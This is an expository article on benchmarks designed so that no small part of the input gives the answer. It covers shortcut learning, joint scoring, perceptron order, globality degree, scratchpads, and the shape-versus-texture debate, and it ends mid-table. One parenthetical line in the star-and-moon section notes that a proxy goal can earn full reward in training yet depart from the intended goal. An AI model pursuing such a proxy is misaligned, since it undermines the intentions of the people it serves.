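# Benchmarks that require global integration instead of local shortcuts, and what they show about generalization

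## What a local shortcut is, and how a test can rule it out

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers, used to score and compare AI models. A score matters only as evidence of an ability, such as recognising objects or following an argument, and it can be poor evidence. Many items can be answered from one small part, like a patch of fur or a telling word, and a model that has learned to detect that part will score well without the ability. Some researchers have responded with benchmarks in which no such part gives the answer. They hope that models that pass these benchmarks will also perform better on unfamiliar data, but only testing the models on such data can show whether they do.

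Nearly all the models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, example by example, until the outputs match the wanted ones. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into small squares and repeatedly updates its description of each square using its descriptions of the others. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and answers questions by predicting one piece after another.

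*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) largely established the current use of the word "shortcut", which it defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

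A *local shortcut* is a rule that gets test items right from a small part of the input and fails when that part no longer predicts the answer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, deliberately created one by blending a handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of small photographs. In one version of the training data, the digit matched the photograph's class in at least 127 out of 128 images, so a network can read the digit and mostly ignore the picture. Shortcuts can also occur in text. In one early collection of questions about images, according to *NaturalBench* (2024), the right answer to questions that began "Do you see a" was "yes" 87% of the time.

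The alternative is *global integration*, which means reaching an answer that depends on the relations among many parts of the input, not on any part alone. The definition of a local shortcut has two halves, locality and fragility, and a rule can meet one without the other. Stripes may identify a zebra from a small patch in almost any photograph, so a rule that relies on them is local but not very fragile. A rule that uses the whole image can still fail when the camera changes.

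A shortcut's fragility concerns *out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness*, which is how well a model maintains its performance on data that differ systematically from its training data. Ordinary testing does not measure this. Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity that made a shortcut work in training is also present in the test set.

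### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated all this with an experiment small enough to follow completely. They drew a star or a moon on a blank canvas of 200 by 200 pixels and trained two networks on 4,000 such images to say which shape was present. Stars appeared only in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, moons only in the other two. A network could therefore learn the shapes, or it could learn the corners. Both rules are perfect on the training data, and nothing in those data favours the one that the experimenters had in mind. (The same difficulty arises with goals, where a proxy goal can earn full reward in training and part from the intended goal elsewhere.)

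One network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer receives every pixel and can treat each position differently. It reached 100% accuracy in training and also did well on new images with the same corner pattern. When the experimenters placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%. That is about what we would expect if the network had learned corners, because a star now lands in a "star" quarter about half the time. This rule is also very local, since one white pixel in a known position is enough to determine the answer.

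The other network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position in the image. It averaged the filter responses over the whole image before producing its output. Averaging discards where a response occurred, so the network could not use the corner rule. It scored 100% both in training and on the moved shapes.

The experiment does not show that the second network recognised whole shapes. With the published filter sizes, each unit in the last filter layer responds to a window of 29 by 29 pixels, about 2% of the canvas, so the point of a star or the curve of a moon may have been enough to tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues note that counting white pixels also works, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Moving the shapes does not break that rule, but varying their size would. Even a perfect score rules out only the shortcuts that the test's design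 breaks.

### Three ways to block the local route

One test design keeps the same parts but changes their arrangement. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions that use the same words in a different order, each with its own picture. For example, one caption reads "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the other reads "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model that uses only which words occur cannot tell them apart. Object anagrams apply the idea to pictures, so the same sixteen square pieces can form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. But rearranging the parts also puts different ones next to each other, and two adjoining pieces or words may form a small pattern that is enough to give the answer, so the test maker has to check for such patterns.

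A second design scrambles the layout of an image, usually with a *patch shuffle*, which cuts the image into squares and puts them back in random order. If a classifier still names the object, it did not need the layout. A drop in accuracy is much harder to interpret. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling also creates false edges where squares meet and can mix pieces of object and background. More generally, the drop reflects both how much the model relied on the removed information and how much the operation damaged everything that distinguishes one category from another. Shuffling can therefore expose a local shortcut, but a drop in accuracy is rather weak evidence that the model integrates information across the whole image.

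The remaining option is to spread the evidence so thinly that no single part is enough. *GestaltBench* (2026) includes figures in coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness, where the viewer recognises the target only through the overall structure of elements that look disordered individually. A long document can spread evidence in the same way. If the question is how many of 500 entries meet some condition, each entry changes the count by at most one. Partial evidence can still allow a shortcut, because a model that reads a tenth of the entries can often guess which of two names is more common unless the test maker keeps the difference between their counts small.

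All three designs depend on a guess about what the local shortcut is, and that guess may be wrong. The practical safeguard is to test a model that cannot solve the task as intended and see how well it scores. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines, and the NaturalBench paper describes a good example. NaturalBench is a benchmark for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The paper reports training GPT-3.5, a language model, on half of the questions and answers from each of six popular VLM benchmarks, without the images. On the other half, GPT-3.5 scored much better than chance, and sometimes as well as a model trained with the images. When the same procedure was applied to NaturalBench, it scored at chance.

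### Matched pairs and the joint score

Pairing the items stops the blind model there. A *matched pair* is two test items with the same parts but different correct answers. The *joint score* is the share of matched pairs, or larger groups, in which a model answers every item correctly.

Suppose a classifier detects the pieces of an image but not how they are arranged. It must then give the same label to a wolf and an elephant made from the same sixteen pieces. If that label is always either "wolf" or "elephant", the classifier is right on one image in every pair. It scores 50% on individual images, which looks like partial competence, but its joint score is 0% because it never labels both images in a pair correctly.

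Scoring images in pairs also lowers the chance of success by guessing. The anagram test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) has nine categories, so random guessing is right one time in nine on a single image and one time in 81, or about 1.2%, on both images of a pair.

Joint scoring, which counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both images right, adds the most information when accuracy on single images is near 50%. If a model gets a share *p* of single images right, its joint score is at least 2*p* − 1, because each error spoils at most one pair. The joint score is at most *p*, which happens when the model gets either both images in a pair right or both wrong. At 50% accuracy on single images, the joint score can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%, while at 95% it must be between 90%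 and 95%.

NaturalBench uses a looser kind of group, in which two different images share two questions and each question has opposite answers for the two images. Its results show the effect on real models, though even the newest of these, o3, dates from 2025.

| | Single answers | One question, both images | Both questions, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
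| BLIP-2 (3B language model) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

BLIP-2 is the telling case. It beats chance on single answers and falls well *below* chance on pairs, which is the mark of a model that tends to repeat its answer whichever image it receives. The o3 row looks similar at first, with a fall from 86% to 55%, but that fall needs no such explanation. If o3's errors were scattered independently, one would expect 0.861² = 74% on pairs and 0.861⁴ = 55% on groups of four, almost exactly what it scored. (This is not proof of independence. Repeated answers push the joint score down, groups of uneven difficulty push it up, and the two could cancel.)

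So a joint score also measures plain unreliability, and with current models it may measure mostly that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was right on all four variants, four times each, those five averaged 85.8%. These families are not matched pairs, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. Across all the models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Some of the errors do look like shortcuts. An AI judge estimated that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the question's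 writers had changed.

Joint scoring does not always rule out local shortcuts. *Back to Square One* (2021) proposes it for twin sentences that differ in a word. In one well-known pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence, and the task is to say who "they" are. The paper argues that scoring each twin separately can inflate results, because simple word associations reveal the answer in some sentences. Giving each group the score of its worst item reduces the problem. But if every sentence in a group contains a cue that reveals its answer, a model can still get full marks using shortcuts alone.

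### What a model can use and what it prefers

Another test combines two conflicting cues in one image, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and records which one the classifier follows. The standard summary is *shape bias*, the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture.

Shape bias measures which cue a model prefers, and that preference can be strong even in a model that uses both cues badly. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A model that names them on 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, though it is ten times better at using either cue. A rise in shape bias over successive versions of a model may likewise mean only that it has become worse at texture. A low shape bias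 can also mislead because, as Jiang and colleagues stress, a classifier that follows the elephant skin may still carry information about the cat's outline in its inner layers, where it does not decide the output.

Neither kind of result shows how much a model depends on a cue in ordinary images, where shape and texture agree. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture (2025)* studies this by suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls, but as with shuffling, the changes can do unequal damage.

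Matched pairs come closest to measuring whether a model can use the arrangement of an image's parts. Both images contain the same local texture, so a model gets no credit for relying on texture alone, and it cannot raise its joint score merely by becoming worse at texture. A high score shows that the model can use arrangement when nothing else works, but not whether it does so when texture would be enough. A low score is less conclusive, because a model with some grasp of the arrangement will still fail if it relies on texture instead.

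### Several things called "global"

Researchers use "global" for at least four demands on a model. In pictures, it usually means spatial layout, or where the pieces lie relative to one another. In captions, it means relations between words, such as who is in what or who does what to whom. In reasoning problems, it means a chain of steps in which a later step needs the result of an earlier one, though each step may be simple and local by itself. In long documents, it often means covering every entry, because a total is wrong if the model skips some, even though their order may not matter.

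In each case, no small part of the input gives the answer, but these demands do not obviously require the same abilities. Counting entries requires no sense of layout, and a model could read the layout of a picture well but still fail at the fourth step of an argument. Success at one is at best weak evidence about the others. For tasks with symbols as input, theorists have a common measure called the *globality degree*, which is roughly the smallest number of input positions that, together with overall symbol counts, provide any useful information about the answer.

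## The theory of tasks that no small part can solve

The globality degree is a recent version of an idea from the 1960s. The best-known learning machine of that time was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It applied many simple detectors to an image, multiplied each output by an adjustable weight, and output "yes" if the sum passed a threshold. Rosenblatt and colleagues showed that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied when such weights exist. They published central proofs in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and gave their best-known account in the book *Perceptrons* (1969).

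### Adding up local evidence

Minsky and Papert treated an image as a grid of black and white squares, and used the word *predicate* for a yes-or-no property of the image. The *order* of a predicate is the smallest number *k* for which a weighted sum of detectors, each depending on at most *k* squares, gives the right answer on every image. The squares need not be neighbours, and the number of detectors is unlimited. If a predicate has high order, it cannot be computed by adding up evidence from small sets of squares.

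Some properties that sound global have low order. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minsky and Papert test for this with detectors that each cover three squares, two ends and their midpoint, and turn on when the ends are black and the midpoint is white. The figure is convex if no detector turns on, so convexity has order at most 3.

Parity, which is whether the number of black squares is odd, is the opposite extreme. Its order equals the number of squares in the whole grid. Three squares are enough to see why. Suppose that detectors looking at one or two squares could do the job. Any such detector is itself a weighted sum of "this square is black" and "both of these are black". Parity stays the same when squares trade places, so we can average the weights over all six rearrangements and the sum will still work. After averaging, the total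 depends only on the number *m* of black squares:

total = *a* + *b* × *m* + *c* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2

This total has to be above the threshold at *m* = 1 and *m* = 3, but not at *m* = 0 or *m* = 2. It would have to rise, fall and rise again, but a quadratic turns only once. Adding a detector that looks at all three squares solves the problem. The number of black squares, minus twice the number of black pairs, plus four times the number of black triples, equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for *m* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same argument works on any grid, but the minimum weight on the largest detector doubles with each extra square.

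A figure is connected if it is all one piece, and the order of connectedness grows without limit as the grid grows. The proof uses a striped image. Every other row is entirely black, and the *m* rows in between may contain any number of black squares. The figure is connected exactly when each of these *m* rows has at least one black square. Suppose detectors that each depend on at most *K* squares could decide this. Averaging within each row turns their sum into a polynomial of degree at most *K* in the *m* row counts. Let the count in the *i*-th of these rows be (*t* − (2*i* − 1))², and increase *t* from 0 to 2*m* in whole steps. The figure is disconnected at each odd *t*, where exactly one of these rows is empty, and connected at each even *t*, where none is. The total, now a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 2*K*, has to cross the threshold 2*m* times, so *K* must be at least *m* and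 therefore grows with the number of stripes.

This result depends on which images the machine has to handle. As Doroudi recalls in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, Minsky and Papert also showed that perceptrons can detect connectedness if no image contains a hole. They can do so with a count that goes back to Euler. The number of black squares, minus the number of pairs of adjoining black squares, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. If there are no holes, this total is the number of pieces, and no detector has to look at more than four squares. The method fails when images can have holes, because a ring of eight squares has eight adjoining pairs and totals 0, so a ring with a separate square beside it totals 1, the same as one solid figure. A benchmark on connectedness whose images happened to have no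 holes could therefore be solved by combining purely local checks.

### Measuring information instead of sums

The transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It works on a sequence of tokens, such as words or characters, in the way that a vision transformer works on its squares. Since it computes far more than one weighted sum, a predicate's order says little about what it can do. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed the globality degree as a better guide. For a task whose inputs have *n* tokens, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

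*I*(*X*ₛ, *P̂*; *Y*) ≥ 1/*n*ᶜ for some constant *c*.

*X* is an input drawn at random from the task, *X*ₛ is its tokens at the positions in *S*, and *Y* is the right answer. *P̂* is the histogram, which records how often each token occurs in the whole input. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *X*ₛ and *P̂* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and it is zero if they are unrelated to *Y*. The right-hand side means this information can shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*. A model needs roughly this much information for *weak learning*, which means beating a guess by a small but usable margin.

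The measure includes the histogram because a transformer can easily ignore positions and average over all its tokens. This also changes which tasks count as hard. Parity of *all* the bits, the extreme case for a perceptron, is easy by this measure because the number of ones gives the answer. Parity of only the first half of the bits is still hard, and its degree grows with *n*, because the total number of ones barely helps.

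### The cycle task

Abbe and colleagues built a test around this measure. The input is a randomly ordered list of arrows between 2*n* nodes, followed by the names of two nodes. The arrows form either two separate cycles of length *n*, with one of the named nodes in each, or a single cycle of length 2*n*, with the named nodes at opposite points. The task is to say whether a path joins the two named nodes.

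With *n* = 3, the list might be a→d, b→e, f→a, c→b, e→c, d→f, and the question might be whether a path connects a to b. The path from a goes through d and f and returns to a without reaching b, so the answer is no. If we replace d→f and e→c with d→c and e→f, the path from a goes through d and c to b, so the answer is yes. Every node has one arrow in and one arrow out in both cases, so counting the arrows at each node doesn't reveal the answer. Any *n* − 1 arrows also have the same probability distribution in both cases, which proves that the globality degree is at least *n*.

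In experiments, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. The smallest model, with about 10 million parameters, failed to learn the task at *n* = 7 or above in 100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each.

In a less careful version of the test by the same researchers, a model seemed to find paths fairly well. They trained it on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 arrows, where connected pairs were one to four steps apart, and it reached about 80% accuracy. But it is possible to score about 82% without tracing any path, by answering "not connected" if the first node has no arrow out or the second has no arrow in, and "connected" otherwise. Almost all of the model's "not connected" answers fitted this rule. On graphs made of cycles, where the rule is useless, the model always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even for nodes two steps apart. This local shortcut came entirely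 from how the researchers had sampled the graphs.

### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

The general claim in this theory is a conjecture. It holds that a standard transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently achieve weak learning on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. (The conjecture excludes some odd input distributions, such as those in which one input is so common that memorising it helps.)

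Abbe and colleagues proved only part of the "only if" half, and for a variant of the cycle task. The variant has either one cycle of length 3*n* or three cycles of length *n*, and its arrows come in blocks, each connecting three nodes to the next three in some order. The answer depends on the combined effect of all the blocks, and swapping some of them gives an answer almost unrelated to the old one. Because a transformer's random initial weights don't favor any order of the blocks, the training signal averaged over these orders is almost the same as if the answers were random. The difference shrinks exponentially with *n*, so the transformer learns nothing useful in any reasonable time.

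The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other and that the positional encodings start out random, but in the experiments' models each token attends only to earlier ones and the positional encodings are learned. So the evidence for the original two-cycle task is a proved lower bound on its degree plus experiments with fairly small models. I think this evidence supports the barrier strongly and the exact "if and only if" claim much more weakly.

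Transformers can represent the solution if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, but training does not find the weights that decide connectivity. Perceptron training, by contrast, finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but no weights let a perceptron with small detectors decide connectedness.

The training data also matter. When Abbe and colleagues mixed cycle tasks of sizes 2 to 7, the model began to beat guessing at size 7 within 30,000 steps, which it had not done in 100,000 steps on size 7 alone. Easy examples lower the globality degree of the mixture, so a network that fails to learn from hard examples alone may still learn when easier ones are added.

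### Writing down the steps

A more reliable way to overcome the barrier is to have the model write intermediate results in a *scratchpad* before it answers. For the parity of many bits, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. For the cycle task, it can write the path node by node, and each step only requires finding the arrow that leaves the current node. Each step then has a globality degree of 2 for parity and 3 for the cycle task, however large the input. Abbe and colleagues compare three ways of training a model to do this.

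An *agnostic* scratchpad, where the model may write anything and is trained only on its final answer, does not help. The proof for the three-cycle variant still applies, and a second conjecture extends the claim to other tasks. The proof and the conjecture both concern training from random weights, so they do not cover a pretrained language model, which may already write useful steps before it is rewarded for its answers.

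With an *educated* scratchpad, the model is trained to reproduce the right steps. The cycle task is then easy to learn even as *n* grows, but the skill generalizes poorly. In one experiment, every graph had 24 nodes, and the search took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the longer searches, even though the inputs were not longer.

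The *inductive* scratchpad fixes this by hiding everything except the question and the latest step. The model can only learn a rule for getting from one step to the next, and that rule doesn't depend on how many steps came before. With this scratchpad, models handled the 12-step searches. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits worked on about 50, and on 55 in some runs. On addition, models trained on up to 10 digits could add numbers with up to 18 in one format, and models trained on up to 4 digits reached 26 in another format that puts random text before each number.

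People supplied the method in both the educated and the inductive case. The results show that a network can learn to carry out a given procedure and, with the right constraints, apply it to larger problems than those it was trained on, but they are not evidence that it would discover the procedure on its own.

### The same problem in pictures

Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, applied the theory to images. Their version of the globality degree is the smallest number of image patches that give at least a chosen amount of information about the answer. It leaves out the histogram, because large patches usually fit together in only one way. They built five datasets, each with a million training images and two equally common answers:

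- *Cycles* shows dots joined by lines, which form either one closed loop or two.
- *Strings* asks the same question about tangled smooth curves, without visible dots.
- *Rectangular* and *circular mazes* mark a start and an end, and ask whether a path joins them. Every maze has two separate regions, whatever the answer, so a blocked-off area gives nothing away.
- *Pointer grids* contain a handwritten digit that selects a row of small photographs of cars and planes. The task is to say whether the first photograph's category appears an odd or even number of times in that row.

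In a control version of the pointer-grid task, the question was whether the first photograph's category was in the majority. A vision transformer learned this version without help, but never learned the odd-or-even version that way. Both answers depend on every photograph in the row, but each photograph gives some evidence about the majority, while seeing all but one of them gives no evidence about parity. So a task can depend on the whole input without being global in this sense.

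Lotfi and colleagues also hid random patches during both training and testing. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a pretrained model still performed well with 90% of each image hidden. On loops with 12 dots, it learned nothing once 30% of each image was hidden.

Vision transformers trained from scratch without intermediate drawings did no better than chance on the main version of every task, at all four sizes from 22 million to 632 million parameters. The researchers then trained models to draw as well as answer. In the single-frame method, the model produces one finished drawing, such as the maze with everything reachable from the start coloured in. Large enough models learned every task except strings this way. The method works because parts of the finished drawing are easy to learn. During training, the model first learned to colour the dot where the colouring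 always starts, then its neighbours, then their neighbours.

The inductive method produces a series of drawings, each made only from the one before, along with a signal for when to stop. It learned all the tasks, and did so with smaller models. The two methods differ most on puzzles harder than those in training:

| Task | Harder puzzles in the test | Single drawing: familiar, harder | Inductive drawings: familiar, harder |
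|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular maze | Longer paths | 100.0%, 54.4% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| Circular maze | Longer paths | 100.0%, 63.0% | 100.0%, 96.9% |
| Pointer grid | 5 photographs per row, not 2 to 4 | 100.0%, 48.6% | 99.5%, 82.2% |
| Cycles | More than 12 dots | 100.0%, 64.8% | 100.0%, 88.2% |

I find the single-drawing column the most instructive for readers of benchmark scores. These tasks offer no known local shortcut and the model solves them perfectly, yet it does little better than chance on longer paths in mazes of the same size. Blocking local shortcuts did not by itself produce OOD robustness. Extra supervision does not explain the inductive method's advantage, because a model that learned from the same series of drawings but produced them all at once also scored 64.8% on larger cycles. Removing the stopping signal lowered the inductive method's score by about 7 points, so most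 of its advantage seems to come from making each drawing depend only on the previous one.

Lotfi and colleagues also gave two of the tasks to general-purpose models, with tools such as code execution switched off. On loops, GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 scored between 62% and 69% with 6 dots, and all three scored at chance with 10 dots. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

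Drawing helps much less when a model already reasons in words. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) describes an add-on that lets pretrained models produce internal sketches between sentences, tested on 500 small mazes where the model had to give the whole sequence of moves. With the add-on, success rose from 70.0% to 72.2% for Gemma3, from 52.6% to 53.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 8.6% to 12.4% for GPT-4o. The first two gains amount to 11 mazes and 2 mazes. These results are consistent with those for Chain-of-Sketch, which compared drawing with no intermediate steps at all. Here the models without sketches already wrote out their steps as text, and on the theory above, text that tracks the position in the maze should lower the globality degree just as a drawing does.

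## Scrambled images and conflicting cues

Mazes and loops like those of Lotfi and colleagues are designed so that a model must use the whole image. Classifying an ordinary photograph may not require this, and researchers have argued since about 2018 over how much of a photograph an image classifier uses. Most of the argument concerns ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used as a reference model.

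### What patch shuffle can show

If a classifier can still name the object after an image's patches are shuffled, it did not need the layout, so a high score on shuffled images is evidence of a local solution. This differs from most benchmarks, where a high score is usually taken to show that the model has the ability being tested.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four image generators and trained a ResNet-50 to identify which generator had made each picture. It was right on 100.00% of pictures from new prompts, where guessing gives 25%. It still scored 99.43% when the pictures were cut into squares 32 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture, and shuffled. A much smaller network that received only 38 texture statistics scored 99.76%. These results show that the layout was unnecessary for the task, but it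 does carry some information, since a ResNet-50 that saw only the outlines of the objects scored 59.50%.

A classifier that first meets shuffled images in the test may stumble over the seams between squares, simply because they are new to it. Training on shuffled images reduces this problem. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, trained a vision transformer only on shuffled ImageNet photographs. They also lined up the cuts with the squares that the transformer takes as input, so no seam fell inside one. On ordinary, unshuffled photographs it scored 79.1%, only 5 percentage points below the same network with normal training. (On drawings and other artistic versions of the objects the cost was 17 points, so the layout may matter more on unfamiliar images.)

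### BagNet, a network that only adds up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took the idea to its limit and built a network that cannot use the layout. It works in three steps:

1. It turns a small window of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, into 2,048 numbers. The network is a ResNet-50 in which filters covering a single position replace many of the usual 3×3 filters, so nothing outside the window can affect these numbers.
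2. A linear classifier, the same one for every window, turns the numbers into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.
3. The network averages each category's scores over all the windows, and the category with the highest average is its answer.

The averaging discards position. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore give such a model better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of one. BagNet resembles the machines that Minsky and Papert analysed, which add up local evidence, except that training also shapes its detectors.

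With 33-pixel windows, each about 2% of the image, BagNet's top five guesses included the right category 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel windows, this top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 made deep learning the standard approach to vision. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

This finding is mainly about ImageNet. A model can come close to a good score without using information about where things are in the image, so a good score is not evidence of global integration. Judging by the windows that contributed most, BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, largely from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering.

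The evidence that ordinary networks work the same way is weaker and depends on the network. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that preserved local patterns but not their positions, and the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also hid patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but in deeper and more accurate networks the patches interacted more.

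A local cue can be a small shape, such as a finger, beak or letter, rather than a texture. Much of the later dispute is about this difference.

### When shape and texture disagree

Brendel and Bethge were also senior members of the team that ran the best-known test of which cue a network prefers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and clock, and kept only those that all four of their test networks recognised.

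A style-transfer program then made the test images. It adjusts an image until a network's internal responses match those for the object photograph in content and those for the texture image in overall statistics. These statistics capture which patterns occur together but not where. The team made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture categories are the same, leaving 1,200.

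The score, called shape bias, is *S* / (*S* + *T*), where *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* is the number that match the texture. For example, people classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks usually classified it as an elephant. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is redrawn with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The network's shape bias rose to 81%. Tests with BagNets helped show that the redrawing had removed local evidence. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylized version. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the figures were 92.9% and 79.0%.

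Because shape bias is a ratio, such a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses shape better. If a network gives the shape answer on 200 of the 1,200 images both before and after retraining, but its texture answers fall from 600 to 50, its shape bias rises from 25% to 80%. The ratio excludes the other 950 images, on which the retrained network gives neither answer.

In practice, most images go uncounted. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21% when they could choose any of their categories, and 20% and 30% when they were restricted to preselected categories. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the shape and texture matches is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the list of allowed answers alone can change the result a great deal. Ignoring the other errors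 can also change a comparison between networks. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a vision transformer had a higher shape bias than a ResNet, but that the ResNet's errors were more like people's when all errors were counted.

Some very high shape-bias scores may come from the loss of texture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report that a ResNet-50 trained and tested on images with added noise had a shape bias of 78% instead of 21%, but its accuracy over 17 difficult image sets was 43% instead of 56%. They also turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and measured a shape bias of 99%, above the human average. They tentatively suggest that this is because Imagen's method of removing noise favours coarse structure over fine detail. The wording of the category names also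 affects the score. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, had a shape bias of 80% with one phrasing and 57% with a combination of 80 phrasings.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested the use of overall shape more directly. Each trial shows one photograph and two synthetic images with the same local patterns in a different arrangement, and the task is to pick the odd one out. A network's choice is the image whose final-layer features are furthest from those of the other two. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People were right 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet was right only 52.6% of the time, although it had the best cue-conflict score of the networks tested.

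This is good evidence that shape bias is not the same as sensitivity to the whole shape, but it probably overstates the stylized network's weakness. The same program made both synthetic images, so a network might pick out the photograph by traces of the synthesis, and stylized training teaches a network to ignore such surface differences. The object anagram test does not have this problem, and Doshi and colleagues report that there too, stylized training raised shape bias with little or no gain in the score.

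A preference can also be quite easy to change. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) applied the same ratio to seven other conflicts, including a picture of one object with the name of another written across it. By default, the vision-language model Gemma-4-12B followed the object in 93.4% of its valid answers. When prompted to follow the text, it did so in 98.7%, so its strong preference for objects was not evidence that it couldn't read. Prompts had much less effect on other conflicts. When the coarse structure of one image competed with the fine detail of another, prompting raised the same model's preference for the coarse structure from 44.1% to 56.5%. People can be hard to steer too. Participants still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shapes and report textures.

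### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Tom Burgert and colleagues, contradicts the earlier paper and makes three objections to the cue-conflict test.

The first is that the textures also contain colour and small shapes. This seems right. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object, so the "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed fairly well about the shapes in cue-conflict images (0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29).

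Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that pools evidence over the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control experiment with the texture only inside the object's outline, and the networks' texture bias was weaker, which fits the objection, though they considered those images harder to interpret.

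The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. Nobody seems to have measured the size of any such effect, and participants told to report textures also used icons.

Burgert and colleagues' own method suppresses one cue at a time. They applied it to 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges. They used a 3×3 patch shuffle to disrupt global shape and a 6×6 shuffle to disrupt local shape as well. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one randomly chosen version, for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear".

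The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. The last column shows whether the network was trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
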